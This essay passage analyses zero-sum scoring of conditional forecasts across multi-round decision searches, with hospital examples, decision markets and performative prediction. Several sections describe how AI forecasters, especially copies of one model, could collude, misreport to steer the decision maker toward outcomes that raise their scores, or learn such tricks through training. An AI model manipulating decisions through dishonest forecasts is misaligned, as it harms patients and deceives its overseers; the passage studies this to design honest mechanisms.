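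Using a new pair of forecasters in each round also removes the problem with paying a fee per round, because forecasters have no reason to prolong the search when the next fee goes to someone else.

The main drawback is the number of forecasters. A search through 1,024 plans needs twenty instead of two, and all of them must know the true probabilities. Each pair must also work out the remaining choices for themselves. The second pair start again with 512 plans, the third with 256 and so on, which roughly doubles the number of direct comparisons the forecasters make. Naming the choice in advance helps because, if the named choice is right, the search ends after one round without calling the later pairs. The decision maker must still have those pairs ready, since the first pair's forecasts depend on what would happen if the search continued.

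### Collusion and shared reward

Using different people in each round does not help if they share their winnings. Suppose one consultancy supplies a different forecaster for each round, and both try to maximise the firm's total score. The firm is then in the same position as the original deviator. Its first forecaster reports a1's distribution for A, its second overstates a1, and together they gain 0.31995.

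A private bribe would do the same. The second forecaster loses only 0.00005 by overstating a1, while the first gains 0.64 if the funder chooses a1 instead of a2, so almost any bribe below 0.64 would leave both better off. The first-round opponent could also offer a bribe, and the funder's choice would then depend on who pays more.

The second pair can help the deviator at no loss to itself. If both of its members report (0.495, 0.5, 0.005) for a1, the funder chooses a1 and their scores still cancel to zero. The deviator gains 0.32 from the first-round opponent, and nobody else loses. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson defines a strong equilibrium as one where no group can change its reports so that some members gain and none lose. Honest reporting by fresh pairs is therefore not a strong equilibrium. It remains an equilibrium only if the forecasters act separately, since either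 member of the second pair could gain 0.00005 by breaking the agreement.

Human forecasters might find such deals hard to arrange, especially if the decision maker hides who served in which round. AI forecasters that are copies of one model may not need to arrange anything. If every copy cares about the total score of all the copies, that total is zero whatever they report, so zero-sum scoring gives them no reason to tell the truth in any round. If copies of one model compete against copies of another, and each copy cares about the total score of its own model's copies, they have the same incentive as the consultancy.

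Copies can also fail to compete when each cares only about its own score. A copy might reason that its rival will make the same report it does, and so expect a tie whether it lies or not. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson suggests that copies would compete if they followed causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its own choice causes. Each copy would then treat its rival's report as outside its control. Hudson describes getting models to reason this way, and to keep doing so, as an open problem.

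The training method affects whether a model would discover the two-round trick. If a network trains against an exact frozen copy of itself, both give the same first-round forecast, so neither has a stake in the second choice. Gradient training then does not push the network towards the trick, even if it adds up the scores from both rounds. Dropout makes the forecasts differ slightly, which creates small stakes. A model that searches over complete strategies could find the trick directly, and developers who keep whichever model scores best over whole searches would reward it for doing so. Hudson's experiments had only one round, so they cannot show how often any of this would happen.

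In a machine-learning system, the same network could therefore serve as a fresh pair in every round, provided its training on second-round forecasts ignored their effect on first-round scores. But developers would have to keep the rounds separate whenever they reward or select the model, because a single total would again reward second-round forecasts for raising first-round scores.

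## What the decision maker's later choices must be like

A category forecast predicts what the decision maker will do, even if they ought to do something else. Philosophers illustrate this with a stock character called Professor Procrastinate. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) describes him as predicting that he will procrastinate and never write a review that he has strong reason to write. Suppose he has not yet accepted or declined the review. The category "accept" contains two actions, writing the review and failing to write it. Writing it would be best for everyone, but the correct forecast for accepting is that no review will arrive. He should decline so that the journal's editor can ask somebody else.

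Hieronymi is more interested in what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. The inductive proof for the category search assumes a happy case in every round. More generally, let π(a | A) be the probability that the decision maker finally takes action a after keeping category A. The correct category forecast is then

Q(A) = Σₐ π(a | A) · Q(a).

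If the decision maker always ends with the best action in A, Q(A) is the forecast for that action. Otherwise, it is a mixture of the forecasts for the actions in A. If each round uses new forecasters and the first-round forecasts do not change π, each category still has fixed outcome probabilities, so the single-round theorem still applies. The decision maker keeps the category with the best Q(A), but this category might not contain the best action.

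### Choosing at random

When the hospital chooses at random in proportion to how attractive each option looks, the grouping matters, as it did with the two operations and one drug. If the hospital splits three equally good treatments into {x} and {y, z}, the treatments x, y and z have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 instead of 1/3 each. No patient is worse off, but a hospital that randomises to test its forecasts tests x twice as often as y. The difference grows with repeated uneven splits, so if the hospital splits off ten equally good treatments one at a time, the first has a chance of 1/2 and the last two have 1/512 each.

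The hospital could correct this by giving each category a weight equal to the total appeal of its members. Let w(a) be the appeal of treatment a, W(A) the total for its category and W the total for all treatments. The chance of a is then

[W(A) / W] · [w(a) / W(A)] = w(a) / W,

which does not depend on the grouping. In the example, {y, z} has twice the weight of {x}, so the hospital keeps it two thirds of the time. However, a category forecast gives only the probabilities of the outcomes, and the hospital cannot calculate the total appeal from these. It could ask the forecasters for the total, but no later event would show whether they had reported it correctly.

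When the treatments differ in quality, the grouping also affects how many patients live. Suppose 80% of patients survive with x, 90% with y and 10% with z. A hospital board always keeps the category with the better forecast, but doctors then pick each treatment within it with a probability proportional to its survival rate.

| Categories | Correct forecasts of survival | Board keeps | Patients who survive |
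|---|---|---|---|
| {x} and {y, z} | 80% and 82% | {y, z} | 82% |
| {x, y} and {z} | 85.3% and 10% | {x, y} | 85.3% |
| {y} and {x, z} | 90% and 72.2% | {y} | 90% |

Every forecast in the table is honest, and the board makes the right choice each time. But the patients all receive the best treatment only when that treatment has its own category. If the board cannot arrange that, it should at least avoid grouping good treatments with terrible ones.

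People may also choose arbitrarily because they cannot rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who considers neither a six-day beach holiday nor a two-month painting course better than the other. She prefers a seven-day holiday to the six-day one, but not to the course. If she has to choose between the seven-day holiday and a category containing the other two options, she might choose the category with the course in mind and later pick the six-day holiday, which is worse than the one she gave up. If the forecasters know that she will pick the six-day holiday, she can see this from a correct category forecast. If she will choose on a whim, the correct forecast is an even chance of each, and she may still end up with the shorter holiday.

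### Wrong turns

A hospital that searches 1,024 treatment plans by halving makes ten comparisons. If each comparison has an independent 2% chance of keeping the wrong half, the hospital reaches the best plan with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With a million plans it needs twenty comparisons, and the probability falls to 67%. To reach the best of 1,024 plans 95% of the time, it could make an error in only about one comparison in 200.

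An honest category forecast includes this risk. Suppose the hospital first compares a standard treatment, with a survival rate of 85%, with the set of 1,024 plans. The best plan in the set has a survival rate of 90%, and any wrong turn leads to a plan with a rate of 50%. The correct forecast for the set is

0.817 × 90% + 0.183 × 50% ≈ 83%,

so the hospital should use the standard treatment. A forecaster who assumed a perfect search would report 90%, and under the optimistic rule the hospital would act on that figure. An honest rival would gain only about 0.005 points per patient from the mistake, which gives the forecasters little reason to study how often the hospital goes wrong.

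Naming the choice in advance helps because it can shorten the search. If the named plan is the best one, the hospital needs only one correct comparison and finds the best plan 98% of the time. If another plan is best, it may need eleven correct comparisons, which would lower its chance to 80%.

Halving is also much less affected by errors than reading a forecast for every plan and comparing the best so far with the next. If the best plan is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, and each comparison has the same 2% error rate, this second method picks the best plan less than 5% of the time.

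A constant error rate is probably too pessimistic, because the hospital is most likely to confuse options that are nearly equal. If it confuses only options whose survival rates are within one percentage point, after ten rounds it ends at most ten points below the best plan. The errors may not be independent either. Suppose they all come from the 2% of doctors who misread every forecast. Each comparison still has a 2% error rate, but the whole search succeeds 98% of the time.

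### When preferences change

A decision maker may choose carefully in every round and still abandon the original plan. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who picks the best plan for spending their money over time will follow it later if everything turns out as expected. In his model, this depends on how they discount the future.

Let λ(t) be the weight someone gives to a satisfaction that is t years away. Strotz showed that they will keep to their original plan if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means discounting the future at a constant rate. Seen from date τ, the relative weight of two later dates t₁ and t₂ is

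kᵗ¹⁻ᵗ / kᵗ²⁻ᵗ = kᵗ¹⁻ᵗ²,

where the t in the first two exponents stands for today's date τ. That date cancels, so the comparison stays the same as time passes. With any other pattern of discounting, the relative weights can change as the two dates approach.

*Planning Problems* has an example of this, in which someone has until Saturday to do a task whose cost grows each day.

In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), this person also gives extra weight to any cost they bear today. The figures below are for the example, in which costs grow by half each day and count double on the day they are borne.

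| | Thursday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cost as it seems on Thursday | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cost as it seems on Friday | – | 3 | 2.25 |

On Thursday, the person plans to do the task on Friday. When Friday comes, Saturday looks better, so they wait again and incur a cost of 2.25. Suppose that on Thursday they ask for a category forecast for "later", which contains Friday and Saturday. A forecaster who believed the plan would report a cost of 1.5, but one who reasons backward reports 2.25. Doing the task on Thursday seems to cost 2, so a person given the correct forecast does it at once.

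Economists such as Peter Hammond (1976) distinguish naive choice, which ignores such changes of mind, from sophisticated choice, which anticipates them. Strotz called sophisticated choice consistent planning, and described it as finding the best plan among those that a person will actually follow. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) calls these plans achievable. Category forecasts lead the decision maker to the achievable plan that best fits their preferences today.

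That plan can still be worse than the one the person wanted. If the task cost only 1.9 on Saturday, they would still put it off on Friday, so the correct forecast for "later" would be 1.9. Doing the task on Thursday seems to cost 2, so they would wait until Saturday, although on Thursday they would have preferred Friday. They could ensure they did it on Friday only by binding themselves in advance, which Strotz called precommitment. His examples include savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine. Precommitment replaces the category "later" with a single action, so nobody has to predict a later choice.

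People may resist a forecast of their own weakness because the later choice is theirs to make. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that responsible people have to plan around their known tendencies to procrastinate, lose their temper or misjudge things. The view that someone thinking about her own future choice should ask only what would be right, and not try to predict it, therefore seems to the paper to go too far. In a category search, outside forecasters make the prediction, and their scores depend on what the person does.

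Preferences can also change because the search removes options. Suppose a hospital does not know whether an infection is bacterial or viral, and wants to minimise its greatest possible regret. Regret here is how many more days of illness the best treatment it could have given would have prevented than the one it gives. The table shows how many days of illness each treatment prevents.

| Treatment | Bacterial | Viral |
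|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | −10 | 12 |

With all three treatments available, the greatest regret is 6 days for A, 7 for B and 16 for C, so the hospital prefers A. Once the hospital has discarded C, the best result for a viral infection is 10 instead of 12, so the greatest regret for B falls to 5 and the hospital switches to B. The correct forecast for the category {A, B} therefore describes B, although the hospital preferred A at the start. *Minimizing Regret* concludes that, under the regret-based rule it studies, decision makers avoid such reversals only if they keep every initially feasible plan in the comparison and their beliefs meet some conditions. Here, the hospital would have to keep measuring regret against C after ruling it out.

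### News between rounds

Strotz thought that people would bind themselves more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are uncertain, they will give something up to keep their options open. A category also keeps options open, and is more valuable if the decision maker will learn something before the next round.

Suppose one of two treatments saves 90% of patients and the other saves 10%, but the hospital does not know which is which. Each is equally likely to be the better one, so each has a 50% chance of saving the next patient. A third treatment has a known survival rate of 70%. If a test before the second round will identify the better of the first two treatments, the correct forecast for the category containing them is 90%. The hospital is right to keep this category, although before the test each treatment in it has a lower chance of saving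 a patient than the third.

The inductive proof replaces a category with its best action, which would give 50% here. The correct replacement is the best plan, where a plan specifies an action for each possible piece of news. If v(a, s) is the value of action a after news s, and P(s) is the probability of that news, then

Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ v(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · v(a, s).

The left side is the value of choosing an action after the news arrives, and the right side is the value of the best action chosen at the start. In the example, these values are 90% and 50%.

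The test does not have to be perfect. If it identifies the good treatment with probability r, the category has a survival rate of 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r), or 0.1 + 0.8r. This exceeds 70% when r is above 75%. If the result arrives only after the hospital has chosen a treatment, the correct forecast is 50% again.

News also makes the grouping important, even for a decision maker who never errs or randomises. Suppose the hospital puts one uncertain treatment in its own category and the other in a category with the 70% treatment. The second category is worth 80%, because half the time the test favours its uncertain treatment, which then saves 90% of patients, and the rest of the time the hospital uses the 70% treatment. The hospital chooses this category and can then no longer follow the best plan, which saves 90% but needs both uncertain treatments to be available after the test. To be sure of reaching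 the best plan, the hospital must keep those two treatments together until the test, or divide up complete plans instead of treatments.

More information can do harm if the later decision maker has different preferences from the person who gathers it. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) studies an agent who gathers information first and decides later, perhaps with changed preferences. An agent who foresees the change may choose not to learn about some attribute of the options. According to the paper, the same model can describe someone who does not know who will make the final decision.

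For example, suppose the hospital cares only about survival, but the doctor on the next shift also wants to avoid side effects. The survival rate is 70% with treatment A and 50% with treatment B. Without a test, the doctor gives A. A test for side effects would lead the doctor to switch to B for half the patients, which would lower survival to 60%. If the hospital can decide whether to order the test, correct category forecasts would put survival at 70% without it and 60% with it, which gives the hospital a reason not to order it.

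### What the forecasters must expect

Backward induction also requires beliefs about how other people will reason. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if players have common knowledge of rationality in a game of perfect information, where they move one at a time and see every earlier move, play reaches the backward induction outcome. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

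The Centipede Game shows how demanding this is. Two players take turns, and each can end the game or continue. Suppose the first player gets £4 and the second gets £1 if the game ends on the first turn. With each turn, the amounts for the player who ends the game and the other player double, so on the fourth and last turn they are £32 and £8. If neither player ends the game, the first player gets £64 and the second gets £16.

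On the fourth turn, the second player prefers £32 to £16 and ends the game. Expecting this, the first player ends it on the third turn to get £16 instead of £8. The same reasoning applies to the second turn and then the first, so the first player takes £4 at once. Both players would have received more if they had reached the fourth turn.

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that rational players would not necessarily continue to follow backward induction after someone had departed from it. If the first player continues, the second player has seen a move that the theory ruled out and might reasonably expect the first to continue again on the third turn. In that case it pays to wait for £32 instead of taking £8. *Backward induction in games* (2000) reports that other critics consider the assumptions behind the method "quite implausible, if not incoherent". Aumann (1998),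 in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that a weaker assumption is enough in this game. If it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally on the turns they actually reach, the first player still ends the game at once. But this result concerns how the game begins, not what the players would do after a surprise, which is the subject of Binmore's objection.

Aumann's theorem does not directly cover the category search, because the competing forecasters in each round report at the same time. But they need similar expectations about the future, because forecasting a category correctly in the first of ten rounds requires predicting how the hospital will choose in the other nine and how the later forecasters will report.

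A surprising forecast can upset these expectations. Suppose a forecaster reports a 60% chance of death for surgery when everyone else knows it is 20%. If the same forecaster will also forecast the individual operations, a rival may suspect that the hospital will choose the wrong operation, and the correct forecast for surgery is then no longer 20%. Using new forecasters in the next round reduces this problem, because one forecaster's mistake reveals little about another, although it reveals more if both are copies of the same AI model.

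*Planning Problems* points to extensive evidence, from experiments and everyday life, that people's naive and sophisticated reasoning both play a large role, in different contexts. This evidence is about people planning around their own future behaviour, so it is only a rough guide to how well forecasters would predict someone else's behaviour.

The decision maker in a category search can be naive if they trust the forecasts. In the postponed-task example, the person only has to compare a cost of 2 on Thursday with a forecast of 2.25 for waiting. But the forecasters have to foresee that the person will put the task off again. If both believe the person's plan to do it on Friday, they both report 1.5, and the person waits. Both forecasts are then wrong by the same amount, so the forecasters tie and neither is penalized.

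## Forecasters who know different things

Zero-sum scoring works because both forecasters lose equally when a patient is hard to predict. If one forecaster knows more than the other, their losses are no longer equal, and the better-informed one again cares which treatment the hospital chooses.

Suppose one forecaster knows that the chance of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without it, while the other always says 50%. The hospital averages the two forecasts for each option.

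| Informed forecaster's report | Average with care | Average without care | Hospital's choice | Informed forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% with care, 90% without | 35% | 70% | care | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| 100% with care, 90% without | 75% | 70% | no care | 0.40² = 0.16 |

The lie gains the informed forecaster 0.07 and raises the patient's chance of dying by 70 points. The hospital never scores the false 100%.

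A forecast of 50% loses 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies. Subtracting the rival's score therefore adds a constant to the informed forecaster's own score, which gives 0.25 − 0.16 with care and 0.25 − 0.09 without it. Hudson points out that an informed forecaster whose rival knows nothing is in the same position as a lone forecaster.

If the ignorant forecaster always said 60% instead, the informed one would earn 0.16 if the patient were treated and 0.09 if not, and so would want the patient treated. The preference flips when the ignorant forecaster's number crosses 55%, so the patient's treatment can depend on an arbitrary number from someone who knows nothing about the case.

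The problem remains under the optimistic rule. If the ignorant forecaster says 50% with care and 45% without it, the informed one can again claim 100% with care. The hospital then compares 50% with 45% and withholds care, and the informed forecaster earns 0.45², or about 0.20.

The gap may cover only some of the options. In an example from the 2023 proposal, two models predict how a user will rate a film. They are equally good except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other model gains if the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, even if the user would enjoy another film more. The weaker model would gain by steering the user away from *Pulp Fiction*, but the two efforts may not cancel out, particularly if the weaker model has no information about its error on this film.

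### What the choice reveals

Unequal knowledge also changes what an honest forecaster should report. Suppose the hospital must choose between an operation, which everyone knows saves 75% of patients, and a new drug, which is equally likely to save 90% or 40%. One forecaster has seen an unpublished trial and knows which figure is right. The other has not, and expects the drug to save 65% on average.

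If the hospital gave the drug regardless of the forecasts, the uninformed forecaster's correct report would be 65%. But if the informed forecaster is honest and the hospital averages the two forecasts, the average for the drug is 77.5% when the drug is good and 52.5% when it is bad, so the hospital gives it only when it saves 90% of patients. A forecast of 65% then loses 0.25² = 0.0625 every time the hospital scores it, while a forecast of 90% would lose nothing.

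The uninformed forecaster therefore does best by predicting what happens *given that the hospital chooses the drug*, which differs from what the drug would cause if the hospital gave it to everyone. Hudson spent much of a research project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that would together keep forecasters honest despite private information. Partly for this reason, Hudson came to doubt that such a pair exists.

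In this case the hospital makes the same choice if the uninformed forecaster says 90%, as long as the informed one stays honest. But the higher figure gives the informed forecaster more to gain from lying. If the drug is bad, they can report 40% for it and claim that the operation saves nobody. The averages are then 65% for the drug and 37.5% for the operation, so the hospital gives the bad drug, and the informed forecaster earns (0.90 − 0.40)² = 0.25.

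With categories, a forecaster also has to consider what later choices will reveal. Suppose there are two new drugs, each independently equally likely to save 90% or 40%. The hospital first chooses between the operation and the category of drugs. If it keeps the drugs, new forecasters who know the truth about both will help it pick the better one. In the first round, one forecaster knows whether drug 1 is good, and the other knows nothing about either drug. The uninformed forecaster could defend any of three figures:

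- 65%, for a drug that the hospital picks blindly.
- 77.5%, if the hospital keeps the drugs whatever the informed forecaster says. At least one drug is good three times in four, and the hospital will find it.
- 90%, if the hospital keeps the drugs only when drug 1 is good.

The informed forecaster honestly reports 90% for the category if drug 1 is good and 65% if it is bad. If the uninformed forecaster reports 77.5%, the two reports average 83.75% when drug 1 is good and 71.25% when it is bad. The hospital then keeps the drugs only when drug 1 is good, so the correct forecast is 90%. But if the uninformed forecaster reports 90%, the averages rise to 90% and 77.5%. Both beat the operation, so the hospital always keeps the drugs, and the correct forecast is 77.5%.

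The correct probability is 90% if the report is below 85% and 77.5% if it is above, so no report is a fixed point, just as in the hospital that gave extra care above a threshold of 70%. The best-scoring report is just below 85%, even though the correct probability is then 90%. The forecast again affects the probability it is about, because it affects which of the informed forecaster's reports will lead the hospital to keep the category.

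The correct figure also depends on how much the later forecasters know. With four such drugs, at least one is good 15 times in 16, and if the later forecasters are fully informed, a category that the hospital keeps regardless would save about 87% of patients. The forecast should include the benefit of their knowledge, just as it should include news that reaches everyone between rounds. A first-round rival's existing knowledge causes more trouble, because it helps determine whether the hospital keeps the category.

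### Prices as advice

Traders in decision markets face the same difficulty. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. Officials would adopt a policy if traders expected better results with it than without it. In a subsidised decision market, the opening price has the same role as the ignorant rival who always forecasts 50%.

People already read ordinary betting prices as advice of this sort. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) infers from them that a Democratic candidate, Platner, was lowering his party's chance of winning by about ten percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The inference depends on how much the price of a Democratic victory changed when the price of his dropping out changed. For example, if the chance of his dropping out rises by 20 points and the chance of victory rises by 2, the implied difference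 is 2/20, or ten points. This works only if the news behind the changes affected the party's prospects mainly by affecting whether he would drop out. Markets that directly trade the party's chance of winning if he stays and its chance if he drops out would not need this inference.

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 blog post by Dynomight, argues that conditional prediction markets would not show what a decision causes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, by Anders_H, gave an election example in 2015 in which a society governed by futarchy makes the wrong decision for this reason.

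Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) restated the case with an imaginary market on whether Tesla should fire Elon Musk. Traders believe a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk enough to wreck the company. If the chair fires him, the rumour is more likely to be true, so traders expect a lower share price after a firing even though they think the firing itself would help.

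Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily solve this. In Dynomight's next example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. A trader who expects others to find out which way coin B lands should pay more for B than for A. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

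Dynomight also proves that no payment formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market refunds all bets when the price is below some threshold. Suppose a trader thinks a coin would land heads 60% of the time in the cases where the price is high enough for a flip. The trader might think it would land heads 40% of the time in the remaining cases, or only 10%. These beliefs imply different overall chances of heads but lead to the same bets, because all bets in the remaining cases are refunded. Chen and colleagues argue for randomising on the same basis.

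A decision maker may not need every price to be honest, as long as the best option has the highest price. In the comments on Dynomight's essay, So8res argued that the reasoning about refunds fails for the trader whose own bid settles the decision. Suppose a coin will be flipped if its price is at least 50 cents when the market closes, and a trader who thinks it has a 40% chance of heads accidentally pushes the price from 40 to 51 cents just before the close. The trader caused the high price, so it isn't evidence that somebody has found the coin to be better than it looked, and the trader should sell. Dynomight accepted that a trader who knows they are bidding last has reason to bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second.

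### Hanson's reply

Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it as a potential problem. He agrees with Dynomight that it can distort prices badly, but thinks decision makers can usually avoid it.

*Decision Selection Bias*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives an example in which speculators should on average favour dismissing a chief executive, but the conditional prices favour keeping him. The board knows exactly how well the company would do in either case, while the speculators know only the range of possibilities. Hanson chose the numbers to produce a worst case. He argues that such reversals are rare, using diagrams that vary the correlation between the company's results in the two cases. The diagrams show how often the mistake occurs across his assumed cases, and real boards may make it more or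 less often.

Bolton Bailey tested the coin example with real traders. He revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the markets closed. According to Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A before the announcement, but the closing prices correctly reflected what each coin would do.

Dynomight answered with a version in which the bias lasts until the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets at once, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number does nothing. The markets are therefore equally likely to close before the revelation or after it. If U is the price of B in dollars, and B is ahead when the markets close early, a trader breaks even when

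½(0.59 − U) + ½ · 0.59(1 − U) = 0,

which gives U ≈ 0.74. The second term has no loss for the case where B always lands tails, because the trader then gets a refund. Coin B trades at 74 cents against 60 for coin A, and if the markets close early the organiser flips the worse coin. With these numbers that lowers the chance of heads by only one point. By the same calculation, though, B would still beat A if its chance of always landing heads were as low as 43%, and the mistake would then cost 17 points.

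Hanson accepts that both versions produce biased prices, but replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before someone decides. He recommends announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If the decision maker doesn't know when they will want to decide, they can run a market before each possible decision with "wait" as a third option. In the coin example, flipping B at once is worth 59 cents and flipping A 60. If waiting is free and someone will eventually reveal B, waiting is worth 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, so the organiser should wait.

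Random decisions also help, because nobody can infer from a random decision what anyone knows. Overcoming Bias suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Hanson says this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

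Even the first half of that claim seems too strong if traders bet on all rejections together. If the system rejects half of all proposals because of hidden information and randomly rejects another 2.5%, fewer than one rejection in twenty is random, so the price still mostly reflects the hidden information. A commenter on the post asked whether the bets should apply only to the random decisions. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes this, and Dynomight had already suggested a version with a 20-sided die, where 19 of the 20 results lead to refunds.

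If the hospital used such a die, and chose at random between care and no care for one patient in twenty, overall mortality would be 0.975 × 20% + 0.025 × 90% = 21.75%. That is 17.5 more deaths per thousand patients than if everyone received the care. Making the random cases rarer saves lives, but it also leaves honest traders with less to gain from correcting a price. A supplier who profits from the hospital's decision still benefits almost every time. The method also requires the person making the decision to take part. For example, one commenter wanted to know what would happen if Apple sued them, but had no way to make Apple decide at random.

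Dynomight and Hanson therefore agree on the arithmetic and disagree mainly about how often a decision maker can stop information from arriving between the price and the decision. In a round of zero-sum forecasting, the forecasters report simultaneously and cannot revise. Each report is new information to the other forecasters, and the hospital decides as soon as it has read all the reports. The procedure therefore reveals new information between the forecasts and the decision, which is the sequence Hanson warns against.

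### Letting forecasters revise

The obvious fix is to publish the forecasts and let everyone report again. In the case with one new drug, the informed forecaster would report 40% or 90%, the other would copy that figure, and the hospital would choose correctly.

Hudson conjectures that, under some combination of scoring rule and decision rule, repeated public forecasts would converge on the best estimate from all the forecasters' information combined, provided the forecasters start with the same beliefs and then receive private information. The inspiration is Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly continue to disagree. That theorem does not cover forecasters who gain by misleading each other, and Hudson has not proved the conjecture.

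Suppose that in the drug case the drug is bad, the forecasters report twice, and the hospital scores only the second reports. The informed forecaster first reports 90% for the drug, and the other believes it and adopts that figure. In the second round the informed forecaster reports 40% for the drug and claims that the operation saves nobody. The hospital gives the bad drug, and the informed forecaster earns 0.25. If the hospital scores both rounds equally, the informed forecaster loses 0.1875 on the first report but still gains 0.0625 overall. A wiser rival would stop believing first reports, but then honest first reports would no longer spread information.

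### Making the forecasters equal

Two copies of one AI model that receive the same inputs have the same knowledge, so neither can profit from the other's ignorance. The hospital then gets the best option according to that model's beliefs, but it gives up the chance to learn from a second forecaster with different knowledge. If the model is wrong about a treatment, both copies are wrong in the same way.

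Copies compete only if each treats the other's report as fixed. If a copy thinks there is a 99% chance that its rival will tell the same lie, the expected loss from falsely claiming that mortality with the care is 95% falls from 0.5625 to about 0.0056. The copy then has only a very weak reason to be honest. Under ordinary quadratic scoring, a forecaster would gain 0.07 when the hospital withholds the care, because untreated patients are more predictable. If earlier training had left the copy with even a tenth of that preference for predictable patients (0.007), lying would become the better choice.

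Hudson takes the dropout experiment as evidence that differences in information within one model do not lead to dishonesty. But dropout makes those differences random, whereas in the hospital and film examples the stronger forecaster knows where the weaker one will go wrong.

Separate models might also become more equal through training. The hope in the 2023 proposal is that two models that start at the same level and train together will stay close, because competition pushes each to correct its weaknesses. Hudson later added that if capable models have similar beliefs, the small gain from finding a rival's weak spots may not be worth the effort. He considers this a stopgap and does not expect it to hold for sufficiently powerful models.

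How small the gap must be depends on the decision rule. Under the averaging rule, even a tiny gap can do great harm. Suppose the first treatment has a 20% chance of death and the second has a 50% chance. The weaker forecaster correctly says 20% for the first but says 51% for the second. The stronger forecaster correctly says 50% for the second but falsely says 100% for the first. The averages are 60% for the first and 50.5% for the second, so the hospital gives the second. The stronger forecaster gains only 0.01² = 0.0001, but the patient's chance of dying rises by 30 percentage points.

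The optimistic rule limits the harm when there are only two outcomes and the hospital uses the quadratic score. Suppose the stronger forecaster knows the truth and the weaker one is never wrong by more than e. Let the best treatment have a death rate of q, and suppose the hospital gives a different one.

1. The weaker forecaster reports at most q + e for the best treatment. The hospital preferred the other treatment, so somebody must have reported at most q + e for that one.
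2. If the weaker forecaster did, the true rate is at most q + 2e, because that forecaster is wrong by at most e.
3. If the stronger forecaster did, their own error must also be at most e. With a larger error they would lose to the weaker forecaster, whereas honesty never loses. The true rate is again at most q + 2e.

A five-point gap in knowledge can therefore raise the chance of death by at most ten points. This limit does not apply to choices like the research funder's, where a superb outcome is possible.

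When the gaps are large, Oesterheld's division of work is safer, because the forecaster who recommends does not compete with the one who predicts. But it doesn't combine what they know. If the forecaster who saw the unpublished trial only makes the prediction, the other will always recommend the operation, because it saves 75% of patients and the drug is expected to save only 65%. The hospital could have saved 82.5% on average by giving the drug whenever the trial showed that it worked.

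## Which effects of a forecast remain

Hudson argues for conditional forecasts on the assumption that a forecast can change the outcome only through the decision maker's choice. Making a separate forecast for each option removes that influence, but not any other influence the forecast might have on the outcome.

Patients also react to forecasts. Suppose a hospital chooses between an operation and a drug, then tells the patient the forecast for the treatment it chose. With either treatment, the patient takes up exercise only if the stated chance of death is above 20%.

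| Treatment | Chance of death with exercise | Chance of death without exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 10% | 30% |
| Drug | 15% | 40% |

If the forecaster reports 20% or less for the operation, the patient does not exercise and the true chance is 30%. If the report is higher, the patient exercises and the true chance is 10%. So no report for the operation can be correct, and the same is true of the drug. The hospital asked about each treatment separately, but each forecast is still self-defeating, as the single forecast was in intensive care.

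When the reaction is milder, a correct forecast can still exist, but a lone forecaster may have a reason not to report it. Suppose a bad forecast discourages the patient, so that the chance of dying from the operation is 15% plus a quarter of the stated figure. The correct forecast is then 20%. Under the quadratic score, a lone forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 5%, which makes the true chance about 16%. The patient is slightly safer than if the forecaster had said 20%, but the real risk is more than three times the stated one.

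Zero-sum scoring removes this motive. If one forecaster says 5%, the other says 20% and the patient hears the average, the true chance is about 18%, so the honest forecaster, who said 20%, scores much better. Competition cannot help in this way when the patient exercises, because there is no correct figure to report.

### Separating the forecast from the outcome

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when a conditional forecast does not influence what it predicts. The cases can be drawn as a diagram with three points, for the forecast, the action and the outcome, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. In Hudson's setting, arrows run from the forecast to the action and from the action to the outcome. The example of the exercising patient adds a third arrow, from the forecast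 directly to the outcome.

Let F be the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome, and let do(F) mean that somebody issues the forecast F. The outcome is *forecast-invariant* given the action if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Once the action is known, the choice of forecast makes no further difference to the probabilities. The diagram guarantees this if the action separates the forecast from the outcome, which requires every route of influence between them to pass through the action.

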